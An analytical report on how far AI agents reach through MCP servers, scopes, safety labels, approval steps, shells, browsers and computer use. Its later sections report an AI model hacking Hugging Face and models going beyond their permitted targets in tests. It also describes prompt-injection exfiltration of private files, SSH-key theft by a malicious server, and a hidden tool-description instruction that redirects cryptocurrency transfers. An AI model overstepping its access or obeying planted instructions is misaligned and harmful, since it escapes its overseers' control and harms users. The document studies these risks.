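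Some of the usage may not come from working agents. A client called "MCP Remote Test" accounts for 24,409 of Context7's total, nearly 9%. Session counts are also a poor guide to the number of people. Orosz and Nilsson note that, oddly, popular public servers can have thousands of daily users and millions of daily sessions.

It is also unclear what Smithery's number of connections measures. Its programming interface calls the same figures "useCount", and a different copy of the directory calls them "uses". That copy lists 22,560 for Exa instead of 57,173, and 19,600 for a server called Mesh instead of 13,669. Whichever copy is older, one server's count fell, so the number cannot be an all-time total. It may cover a recent period, but Smithery does not define it there.

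#### What a call count depends on

Calls are the closest of these signals to what agents do, but the number of calls partly depends on how a developer divides the work among tools. Context7 received 4,150 calls to a tool that, judging by its name, finds a software library's identifier, and 2,096 to one that fetches the documentation. If the developer had combined the two tools, the server would have recorded at least a third fewer calls for the same questions.

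Use can be as uneven among the tools on one server as it is among servers. Exa's page on Smithery lists 40,623 calls, of which 36,436 were to web search and 4,113 were to fetch a page. The other tool names received 74 calls in total. Stein's assumption that one installation means one use of every tool would be badly wrong for Exa.

The totals also include requests that almost certainly failed. Twelve of the calls to Context7 used neither of its two main tool names, and one of those had search text in place of a tool name. A service's calls can also be split across separate listings. Another publisher's Context7 entry on Smithery has 1,217 calls, so counting only the main entry would miss about a sixth of the combined total.

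### Volumes that the publishers report

Companies and foundations behind MCP have published much larger numbers since Stein's data ended. The best-documented number is for downloads of software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries programmers use to build MCP servers and clients. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, who maintain the protocol, report more than 700 million SDK downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Total downloads since launch had passed 5 billion, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Their chart covers the kits for Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby, but includes C# and Rust only where monthly data exist.

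These figures come from public package repositories, so outsiders can check them. They count SDK downloads, not servers. A machine downloads an SDK whenever it installs any program that depends on one, including chat applications and automated tests. The rate is about 270 downloads a second, most of which must be machines reinstalling software.

Readers easily mistake download counts for human activity. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* repeats an estimate that local MCP servers had 67 million downloads in April 2026, divides it by about 50 million developers worldwide, and concludes that each developer downloads more than one server a month. A far smaller group of developers would produce the same total if their agents ran in disposable machines.

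Data on tool calls is public only when companies choose to release it. Claude made more than 1.2 billion calls a month through MCP-compatible integrations in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITmedia's report on a talk Soria Parra gave in Japan that September. ITmedia did not report which tools Claude called, or how many of the calls changed anything.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026. That is nearly a doubling every month, and the foundation says calls more than doubled in August. It cites a post on X and gives no absolute number, so the rise could have started from ten thousand calls or ten million.

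Part of the increase may come from calls that previously went through other kinds of integration. OpenAI was extending ChatGPT's support for MCP during those months, including tools that take actions, and any call that switched to MCP would count as MCP growth. One request can also produce several calls. In the foundation's example, a request for help preparing for a meeting may trigger separate calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. If a newer model checks four sources where an older one checked two, calls double while the user's accounts and permissions stay the same.

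Two companies that run their own MCP servers reported growth over the same summer. Resend, an email service, said its monthly MCP calls doubled between July and August and passed a million. Railway, which hosts software, said its daily MCP users grew by more than 500%, and that deployments and logs were among the most common calls. Railway's report is more useful for judging reach because it identifies common operations. A deployment, unlike reading a log, changes software that is running for other people.

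## What a connected tool is permitted to do

An agent can use Railway's server to read a log or start a deployment, and either action adds one to the call count. A particular agent's permissions determine whether it may start a deployment, but neither registries nor call counts record those permissions.

### Where the authority comes from

Five things determine whether a tool call succeeds:

- The server's code sets the outer limit. A mail server with no delete function cannot delete mail, however powerful the login.
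- The credential is the key or token that the server presents to the outside service.
- Scopes are limits attached to the credential, such as "read mail" or "send mail". A user normally accepts them at sign-in.
- The account behind the credential has rights of its own. A token cannot open a folder that its owner cannot open.
- The AI application may ask a person to approve the call before forwarding it.

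For remote servers that require sign-in, MCP uses the OAuth 2.1 standard. The user logs in with the service, which then issues a token with certain scopes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample scopes for a data service. An agent that writes reports gets `data:read` and `analysis:run`, while an agent that moves data between systems also needs `data:write` and `data:export`.

If *C* is the set of operations in the server's code, *S* the set that the scopes cover and *A* the set that the account may perform, then the agent can perform

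$$P = C \cap S \cap A$$

subject to any approval step. Enlarging one of these sets achieves nothing if another still excludes the operation.

Suppose a server for a code host has three tools, which read, edit and delete repositories. Three people connect it:

| Person | What the account allows | Scope granted at sign-in | What the agent can do | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Read one repository | Full access | Read one repository | 1 |
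| Cautious developer | Read, edit and delete 40 repositories | Read only | Read 40 repositories | 40 |
| Hurried developer | Read, edit and delete 40 repositories | Full access | Read, edit and delete 40 repositories | 120 |

All three use the same server and tools. The contractor granted the widest scope, but their agent has the least reach. Real services also differ in how finely they divide their scopes. If a code host offered a single scope for all changes, a developer who wanted an agent to edit files would have to let it delete repositories too.

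Scopes tend to grow over time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes as developers add features and keep them all when developers remove features.

#### When the user's own rights do not apply

The formula assumes that the server acts for its caller, which is not always true. Some servers use one key for everybody, so a stranger who connects gets the rights of the key's owner. In one of Padilla's scans, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential. Padilla also reports that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, but many of those used a fixed token or an API key instead. The scans excluded servers that required a login at first contact, so the share without OAuth is probably lower among remote servers in general.

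A login also doesn't settle what an agent is permitted to do. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* cites earlier work which found that servers commonly store one authorisation and reuse it no matter who makes the next call. If the hurried developer signs in first, the contractor's agent might then be able to delete repositories. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity standard, points out that when one agent passes a job to another, the OAuth token identifies only the last step. The token therefore doesn't show the service who started the job.

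*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reports that local servers mostly run with the operating-system rights of the application that started them. A local weather server can therefore usually open any file that its user can open, even if its current code never does. The next version could start opening those files without any new permission.

### Safety labels

MCP lets a developer attach four optional labels to a tool. `readOnlyHint` means the tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` means it may delete or overwrite something. `idempotentHint` means repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect, and `openWorldHint` means the tool deals with outside systems such as the web. Applications could use these labels to decide when to ask the user for approval.

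In Afsar's random sample, 1,626 of the 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no labels. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had labels on all of them and the other 122 had labels on none. Developers probably make this choice once for a whole server or inherit it from a template.

This all-or-none pattern makes the 58.8% less precise than a sample of 2,766 tools would suggest. The largest server had 300 tools, so a different decision by its developer would have moved the figure by 11 percentage points. Counting servers is safer, and 63% of them had no labels (95% interval, 56% to 69%). Afsar also found that only 41.5% of tools lacked labels in the hand-picked set of well-known servers, which is another way such sets look better than the registry.

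Other collections have very different rates. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found labels on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%). *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found the labels widely used among 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry. Afsar's servers were all local npm packages, so 58.8% does not describe the registry as a whole.

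Even a complete set of labels would only record what developers say about their own tools. Under the MCP specification, applications should not trust labels unless they trust the server, and should treat a tool without labels as destructive.

#### Whether anyone asks before a destructive call

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step in the server (95% interval 82–95%). Another 8.9% have one, but the model can supply the confirmation itself by setting an input such as `confirm=true`. The paper counts a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The estimates are based on code from the 200 most-starred eligible repositories in the official registry and 800 others chosen at random.

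The application determines whether a tool call needs the user's approval, and most applications do not ask for it by default. Of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits, 32 had no approval step under default settings, and only seven asked before ordinary MCP calls. Labeling a tool as destructive did not change whether approval was required in 39 of the 41. Some developers leave out a confirmation step because they expect the application to have one, and the makers of developer kits leave it to whoever builds the application.

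When Yao and colleagues paired the destructive tools with 25 of the applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%. Both figures weight every application equally, so they do not measure how often users get the chance to refuse.

If every application asked for approval before calling any tool without a reassuring label, the share of unapproved pairs would fall to 5.4%. But users would also be interrupted more often for harmless calls. Among tools that the researchers' program wrongly flagged as destructive, users of the 25 applications would be asked for approval in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. People who have to approve that many harmless calls may stop reading the requests.

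The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose developers marked them as read-only or non-destructive, so the figure also gives a rough idea of how often labels mislead. Some of the developers made mistakes, but others may, in good faith, define "destructive" differently from the researchers. For example, a developer might label an email tool "non-destructive" because it deletes nothing.

### What the servers' code can touch

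In the summer of 2025, Li, Li and colleagues searched the code of 2,562 servers from MCP Market for functions that use four kinds of resource (*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, 2025). They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 (24%) and direct use of memory in 25 (1%).

They conclude that less popular servers are more aggressive, because servers with ten stars or fewer account for 1,837 "API calls" out of the total. But the totals in that table add up to exactly 2,562, and its columns add up to the numbers of affected servers. The table must count servers, and most servers have few stars. Dividing by the number of servers in each group reverses the conclusion:

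| GitHub stars | Servers | Use the network | Use system functions | Use files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

Popular servers are more likely to access files and use system functions, probably in part because they are larger programs, which have more places where such functions can appear.

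Bühler and colleagues found even higher rates among 296 of the most-starred servers in another directory, PulseMCP. They used language models to read each server's code and list the capabilities it needs. The lists included outgoing network access for 83.1% of the servers, reading environment variables for 79.6%, reading files for 74.1% and writing files for 49.3%. On 48 servers that two of the researchers also assessed by hand, the models found 96% of the capabilities those two had identified.

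Popularity accounts for much of the difference in file access, because 56% of the servers with over 100 stars in the earlier study used files. It does not explain the difference in network access, since 54% of those same servers used the network. The earlier search may have missed servers that reach the network through a vendor's software library instead of calling network functions directly.

Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program, and developers often keep API keys in them. One developer who reviewed the results of Bühler and colleagues objected that a server should get only the variables it uses. Without such a limit, a server that needs one key may be able to read the keys for other services.

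### Scopes granted in practice

Kraishan scanned 14,353 registered servers for, among other things, four code patterns that suggest over-broad authority, such as a request for every available scope. These patterns matched 127 servers, or 0.88%. Kraishan then checked 42 of the findings by hand and judged only 10 to be real, a precision of 24%. At that rate, about 30 servers, or 0.21% of those scanned, would have over-broad authority.

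Kraishan's results do not show that over-broad scopes are rare. The correction removes false alarms but does not account for cases the scanner missed. Kraishan checked 120 unflagged files and found no over-broad authority, but if 1% of such files had the problem, a sample of that size would include none of them 30% of the time. One person did all the labelling, and code patterns often cannot show whether a service enforces a broad scope.

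The larger difficulty is that the scan could detect only scopes that developers had written into their code. The hurried developer and the cautious one run identical code but grant different scopes at sign-in, and the code host or their employer holds the record of that choice. There seems to be no public count of the scopes that users grant to agents, although each large service could produce one from its records of active tokens.

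### Weighting tools by privilege

An analyst who knows each tool's permissions can score tools by them instead of counting every tool as one. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scores security flaws in a similar way. It rated 222 server repositories by how likely an attack on each flaw is and how much damage it would do, and most were rated "High" or "Very High". Scores that cluster near the top barely distinguish one case from another, so a scale for privilege needs wide steps.

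The following scheme multiplies four factors:

1. The operation scores 1 for reading, 3 for a reversible change and 10 for an irreversible one.
2. The sensitivity of the system scores 1 for public information, 3 for routine internal data and 10 for private or valuable data.
3. The breadth of the account scores 1 for a single item or public page, 3 for one person's account and 10 for a whole organisation.
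4. The approval factor is the share of harmful calls that would get past a person. It is 1 if nobody asks and, as a guess, 0.1 if someone must approve each call.

Multiplying the factors makes sense because how much each one matters depends on the others. For example, an irreversible change to a scratch file matters little, and so does broad permission to read public web pages.

| Tool | Operation | Sensitivity | Breadth | Approval | Score |
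|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send mail from one person's account | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 300 |
| Delete any customer record, with approval | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Search one person's mail | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Edit one person's calendar | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 27 |
| Look up the weather | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first factor is a simplification. Trofimov and Novikov argue that the effects of tool calls do not fit on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. If an agent repeats a call because it got no answer, deleting a file a second time changes nothing, but paying an invoice a second time doubles the cost. A company can also withdraw an offer, but that does not undo what a supplier has already done in response.

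#### Changing the weights

The next table scores the same five tools with different numbers. In the "gentler" column, the steps are 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 3 and 10, and approval halves the score. The last two columns keep the original steps but change the approval factor.

| Tool | Original | Gentler | Approval has no effect (1) | Approval nearly perfect (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send mail | 300 | 18 | 300 | 300 |
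| Delete customer records | 100 | 13.5 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Search mail | 30 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Edit calendar | 27 | 8 | 27 | 27 |
| Look up the weather | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every column, sending mail ranks above searching mail and editing the calendar, which both rank above looking up the weather. These orderings hold for any weights that increase from step to step, because in each pair the higher-ranked tool scores at least as high on every factor and higher on at least one.

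The order of the other five pairs depends on the weights. Searching mail ranks above editing the calendar only if the step from routine to private data is larger than the step from reading to reversible change. With the original steps, the deletion tool's score is 1,000 times the approval factor, so it ranks above sending mail if the person would approve more than 30% of harmful calls, and below searching mail if they would approve fewer than 3%.

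This means an experiment could resolve part of the argument about weights by measuring how often people approve harmful calls. The score also depends heavily on the application. If a user moves the deletion tool to one of the many applications that never prompt for approval, its score rises from 100 to 1,000, even though the server and login stay the same.

#### Are the weights arbitrary?

The weight of 10 for private data is a judgment, and another analyst could reasonably choose 5 or 50. But an unweighted count gives every tool a weight of one, so a weather lookup counts as much as a tool that can delete every customer record. Hardly anyone would choose equal weights deliberately, and they remove even the five orderings that hold under every reasonable choice of weights.

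This reply shows that equal weights are not neutral, but it doesn't show that any other set is right. A plain count also has the advantage that nobody can adjust it to get the trend they want. Weighted totals are especially easy to adjust. With the original weights, the five tools sum to 458, and adding 100 weather tools raises the total by 22%. The gentler weights keep the five tools in the same order, except that searching mail and editing the calendar swap places. Yet with those weights, the same addition more than triples the total, from 46.5 to 146.5. The plain count would go from 5 to 105.

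An analyst should therefore publish the four factors for each tool so that readers can apply their own weights, and should treat a change in the total as real only if it appears under several sets of weights. Stein's occupation-based stakes scores could help set the sensitivity factor.

### Combinations of tools

Adding up scores for individual tools misses what an agent can do by combining them. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that writes documentation using one server to read and write local files and another to fetch web pages. Under the scheme above, reading one person's private files scores 30 and fetching a public page scores 1, for a total of 31. But an attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent read a private file and then request an address on the attacker's website that contains the file's text. The scheme counts both operations as reading, even though the second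 sends the private text to the attacker.

In one test, a deliberately malicious server needed both file access and network access to steal an SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. With no restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out. When the researchers blocked its network access, it could still read the key but could not send it. When they also restricted its file access, it could not read the key.

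Tools can also affect each other through their descriptions, because the model reads all of them. In another test, a time server came with a hidden instruction to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer to a particular address. The time server needed no access to the wallet, since the agent would make the transfer with a different server's tool. Limits on what each server could access did not stop this attack, because both servers stayed within their permissions.

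An agent can leak private data by combining a tool that reads it with a tool that can send data out. If an agent has *p* tools of the first kind and *q* of the second, it has *p* × *q* such pairs, so the number of risky pairs grows faster than the number of tools. Adding a web-fetching tool creates ten risky pairs if the agent already has ten tools that read private data, but none if it has no such tools. No fixed score for the web-fetching tool can be right in both cases, so an analyst has to assess the whole set of tools connected to each agent.

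Combinations of tools can cause harm even without an attacker. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, and the trip is €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has a flight but nowhere to stay. A spending limit of €1,000 on each tool would have allowed both bookings.

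## Reach through shells, code, browsers and computer use

A general-purpose tool lets an agent reach systems that nobody listed when building the tool. The main kinds are the command line, code execution, the browser and computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent with one of these can often reach a system without a dedicated server for it.

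### How the four tools work

On a command line, or shell, the agent sends a line of text and the computer runs it as if the user had typed it. The agent can then read and change the user's files, start any installed program and use any credential stored on the machine. A developer's laptop often holds keys for a code host, a cloud provider and a few databases, so an agent with a shell there can reach all of them. It can reach almost nothing from a shell on a new virtual machine with no keys and no network.

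With code execution, the agent writes a program, a machine runs it, and the output goes back to the model. If the machine has an open network connection, the program can send a request to any API on the internet, though a private API requires a key.

A browser tool gives the model a page's text or a screenshot, and the model responds with clicks, keystrokes or a new address to open. The tool reaches any public website and every account the browser is already signed in to, with no separate permission needed for those accounts.

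Computer use extends this to the whole screen. The model receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a click at a certain point. A program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. The model can therefore operate software that has no API, such as an old expenses system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and tidying calendars among the jobs its model can do this way.

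Some of these tools come with the model, so they never appear in a registry. Google built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, after previously offering it only as a separate model, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Developers using Gemini 3.5 Flash could then let an agent operate a browser, phone or desktop without anyone publishing an MCP server.

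### One tool against thousands of listings

A narrow server adds at most a few hundred operations on one system to an agent's reach. A shell counts as one tool, but an agent with a shell and the developer's GitHub key can call any operation in GitHub's API that the key permits, including the many that the official server's tools leave out. If the keys for the cloud provider and the databases are on the same laptop, the agent can use the shell to reach those systems too.

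How much reach a tool adds depends on which tools the agent already has. A shell may add thousands of operations to an agent that already has 50 servers. If the agent had the shell first, the 50 servers would add access only to systems whose credentials are not on the machine.

However, it is easy to overrate access to "any website", because most web pages are only there to read. A browser that can open a billion pages gives an agent a billion reading triples, of which its user may care about 20, so any browser would outweigh everything else in a plain count of triples. Stein even classes a web search server as general-purpose, although it doesn't modify anything.

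### Code that calls tools

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, proposes presenting tools as code files so that their definitions take up less of a model's input. The agent looks through a folder of connected servers, opens the files it needs and writes a program that calls those tools.

In Anthropic's example, a user wants to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the whole transcript and then writes it out again for Salesforce, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the model writes code to make the transfer, the transcript goes from one service to the other without passing through the model. Loading only the tool definitions the task needs also cuts their size from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

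*Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, describes a version from Cloudflare that gives the model a single tool for running code, however many servers the user has connected. They argue that models are better at writing code than at making tool calls because models have trained on millions of real programs but only on contrived examples of tool calls. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, and can contact only the connected servers. This version therefore gives the model fewer tools without letting the agent reach any additional systems.

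In *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post, Carey applies the technique on the server's side. Cloudflare's own API has more than 2,500 endpoints, the addresses to which programs send particular kinds of request. Defining a tool for each would take 1.17 million tokens, more than the most advanced models could hold when Carey wrote. The new server has two tools, `search` and `execute`, which together take about 1,000 tokens. The agent writes code to search the list of endpoints, then more code to call the ones it has found. The same two tools cover each new Cloudflare product, so the agent's reach grows while the server and tool counts stay the same.

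Organisations can now do this with servers from many companies. A Cloudflare portal puts an organisation's MCP servers behind one address, and Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) makes the technique available on all of them. An agent that connects in this mode gets one code tool. If the portal has 30 servers with ten tools each, anyone counting from outside will find one tool instead of 300.

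Counting tool calls does not solve the problem, because one call can send many requests. In Carey's example, an agent looks up a website's defences against attack in four tool calls, one of which sends two requests to the API. A longer program could send hundreds in one call. Safety labels also become less informative, since reading a setting and deleting a website would both go through `execute`, and no single label fits both.

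### Command-line programs against MCP servers

Some developers have stopped using MCP servers with agents that have a shell. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, writes that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because he finds command-line programs and code libraries more effective. An agent can get a command-line program's list of options and read only the ones it needs. Carey sees the same advantage but objects that not every agent has a shell, and that a shell gives attackers far more to exploit than a sandbox does.

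Varda and Pai defend MCP while granting that almost every server wraps an existing API. In their view, MCP is valuable because it gives an agent one standard way to connect to a service, get permission and find the documentation, even if the service's developers have never heard of the agent. A survey by Zuplo (2026), which sells API management software, supports the point about wrappers. Of the people building MCP servers, 58% were wrapping an existing API and 23% were creating a new one. The survey also found that 72% expected to use MCP more over the following year, but Zuplo recruited from its own contacts and the MCP community, who were likely to favor it.

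If a developer removes the GitHub server and lets an agent use GitHub's command-line program instead, the count of connected servers falls by one, but the agent's reach stays the same or grows because the command-line program usually covers more operations. This mostly applies to coding agents. An office worker's assistant seldom has a shell, so its alternative to a dedicated integration is a browser or computer use.

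### Tools that agents write

An agent that can run code can also make its own tools, which don't need registry entries. Anthropic describes agents that save working code as functions and reuse them, gradually building up a collection of their own.

Stein argues that agents expand what they can do when they create tools, with no human effort to slow them down. This is clearly true when an agent writes a tool for other agents that cannot run code themselves. But a saved function adds no new operation for the agent that wrote it, because that agent could already run the code. It does make success more likely, since code that worked once will probably work again, while a fresh attempt could contain a new mistake.

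### What keeps a general-purpose tool out

A program can reach only the addresses its network allows. The sandbox Carey describes blocks outside requests by default, and an operator can open it to chosen addresses. An agent in such a sandbox has a nominally general-purpose tool, but its reach may be as narrow as that of a single server.

Sign-in pages stop an agent that has no password or cannot read the code a site sends to the user's phone, but only until the user signs in and hands over the browser.

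Many websites also try to block automated visitors. They look for signs such as very fast clicks or a data-centre internet address, then show a puzzle or refuse to load the page. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, runs its own copies of 31 web services partly to avoid these blocks. It also sends web traffic through a residential proxy, which makes requests appear to come from a home connection. Agents would probably do worse on the live sites that the copies imitate.

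A site's owner may object on legal grounds too, for instance because the terms of use forbid automated access. If the user has authorised the agent but the site has not, an analyst has to decide whose authority counts, because the definition of reach doesn't specify this. A legal threat can also end the use of a route that still works technically.

### How often computer use succeeds

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent submits an expenses claim. It has to read the guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them with bank charges and look up an employee's details in an old report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld.

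The test checks the computer's final state against about 27 checkpoints per task. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains the two resulting scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full completion score of 0%.

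When OSWorld 2.0 was released in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of its tasks. The same model had scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the original test. Later scores come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*. Snorkel AI is a research partner of the benchmark, and Steel.dev also compiles results that AI companies report for their own models.

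| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original release |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher entry | 44.33% | 77.67% | Maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower entry | 31.43% | 68.31% | Maximum effort |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | 39.25% | 69.56% | Maximum effort |
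| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's own control software |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6% | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not listed | 69.2% | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |

Snorkel AI's leaderboard has two entries for Claude Opus 5 with identical settings but full-completion scores 13 points apart, and Snorkel AI does not explain the difference. The higher score, 44.33%, does not match any whole number of tasks out of 108, so it may be based on fewer tasks (43 out of 97 would fit) or on an average of several runs. Anthropic's partial score for the model, 70.6%, is closer to the lower entry. The best models therefore probably fully complete between 30% and 45% of these tasks.

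Steel.dev warns against ranking the rows too finely because a second release of the benchmark in August changed both the tasks and the grading. In late November, it also listed no scores for the new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a launch on 17 November.

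Agents succeed much less often on longer tasks. In the original results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, while none of the models compared by task length completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Agents do much better on simpler tasks, even on live websites. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 web tasks, in a test the company designed and ran with its own software.

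Cost also limits use. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on *OSWorld 2.0*, or around $350 per fully completed task. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, later reported fully completing 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per fully completed task.

### Expected reach

These scores suggest a measure that combines what an agent can get into with how well it works there. Expected reach is access multiplied by the chance of success, added up over everything in the agent's set of triples:

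$$E = \sum_{r \in R} p_r$$

Here $p_r$ is the chance that the agent succeeds at operation *r* when it tries. An analyst can also multiply each term by a weight for privilege.

Suppose an agent has dedicated servers for five systems, performs one operation on each and succeeds 95% of the time. Its expected reach is 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. Another agent has only a browser, which opens the same five systems and 45 more, with a 40% success rate. Its expected reach is 50 × 0.4 = 20. An agent with both would use the better route to each system:

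$$5 \times 0.95 + 45 \times 0.4 = 22.75$$

Adding the browser to the five servers raises the total by 18, while adding the servers to the browser raises it by only 2.75. If a new model raises the browser's success rate from 40% to 60%, the total rises 40% to 31.75 with no new tool.

Between June and November 2026, the best full-completion score on *OSWorld 2.0* rose from 20.6% to at least 31%. The expected reach of an agent that relied on computer use for long office tasks therefore grew by about half or more, although some of the rise may come from changes to the test.

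For someone worried about accidents, multiplying by the chance of success is misleading, because an agent can do damage while failing at its task. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent uploaded a software project together with a secret key that it should have removed. Another saw that a disk had 398 megabytes free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and ran out of space. Attackers can also repeat a failed attempt. At a 20% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

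$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

A low success rate is still weak protection, even though real attempts are not independent. A site that blocks an agent once will probably block it again.

### Acting where nobody had connected the agent

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had acted on outside systems without an integration or authorisation. In one case, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI decided in August to slow its development of frontier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*.

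A count of integrations could not have shown that those agents could affect Hugging Face. Listings, connectors and granted permissions record what people have set up for an agent. They limit what it affects only if the agent keeps to them or something else, such as a closed network, stops it from going further. To assess security, an analyst would also need to know which systems an agent could enter without permission, and nobody can list those in advance.

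The agent's behaviour also depends on the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks, ran it without the safeguards used in its products, and recorded how often the models went beyond their permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. A count of tools could not have predicted this difference. However, these are OpenAI's results for its own models, and a zero in a limited number of trials does not rule out a small risk. The disclosures also do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

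### The case for dedicated integrations

TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* suggests that businesses may no longer need purpose-built connectors, because a model that can use a computer will handle many tasks without them. Defenders of connectors reply that connectors are more reliable and that someone has authorized their access.

Using a browser can be less reliable than using a dedicated tool because it takes more steps. An agent might update a customer record with one call to a dedicated tool but need ten clicks in a browser. If each click succeeds 98% of the time and any miss ruins the task, the agent completes the browser task about 82% of the time ($0.98^{10}$). Agents can often correct a wrong click, so the true gap in reliability is probably smaller.

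On longer tasks, better integrations would solve only part of the problem. An agent with a perfect connector to the expenses system could still claim the wrong amount. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents failed mainly because they forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work, rather than because of trouble with clicking or coding.

The same test does not show which route works better, because the agents could mix them. GPT-5.5 used code, APIs and files for 78% of its activity, even though the benchmark is meant to test work through the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 used those methods for 37% of its activity and the screen for another 37%, and it completed slightly more tasks. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute that result to the route they used.

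The argument about authority is stronger. A user who connects Cloudflare's server can limit the agent to chosen scopes. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes a service that stores a user's tokens after one sign-in and supplies the right one for each connection. An agent using a browser signed in to the same account can usually do everything the user can, so a connector's limits hold only if the administrator also keeps the agent's browser out of that account.

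## Connectors in commercial assistants and inside organisations

An office worker who wants an assistant to read their mail usually picks a connector from the directory run by the assistant's maker. Most connectors use an MCP server, but the directory has its own admission rules, and an administrator often has to allow the connector first. Companies also build servers for their own systems that they don't list anywhere. Public counts miss these servers, and outsiders can only estimate how many there are.

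### What the directories list

Claude's directory grew from around 50 connectors in January 2026 to 369 on 19 June, according to an outside count by the web directory DirJournal (2026). In September, Anthropic opened a marketplace for connectors and plugins with more than 2,000 entries, according to etailment's *Anthropic startet Claude Marketplace mit über 2.000 Plug-ins* (2026). On 28 October, Anthropic's *Claude Marketplace* still gave the figure as "over 2,000". On 10 November, Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) put the total above 9,000, including community-built entries.

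If the last two figures were both current, the marketplace gained about 540 entries a day, nearly three times the rate of the official MCP registry that summer. More likely, the October page was out of date or Anthropic had started counting community entries it used to leave out. Spread over the 41 days since the end of September, the same rise comes to about 170 a day.

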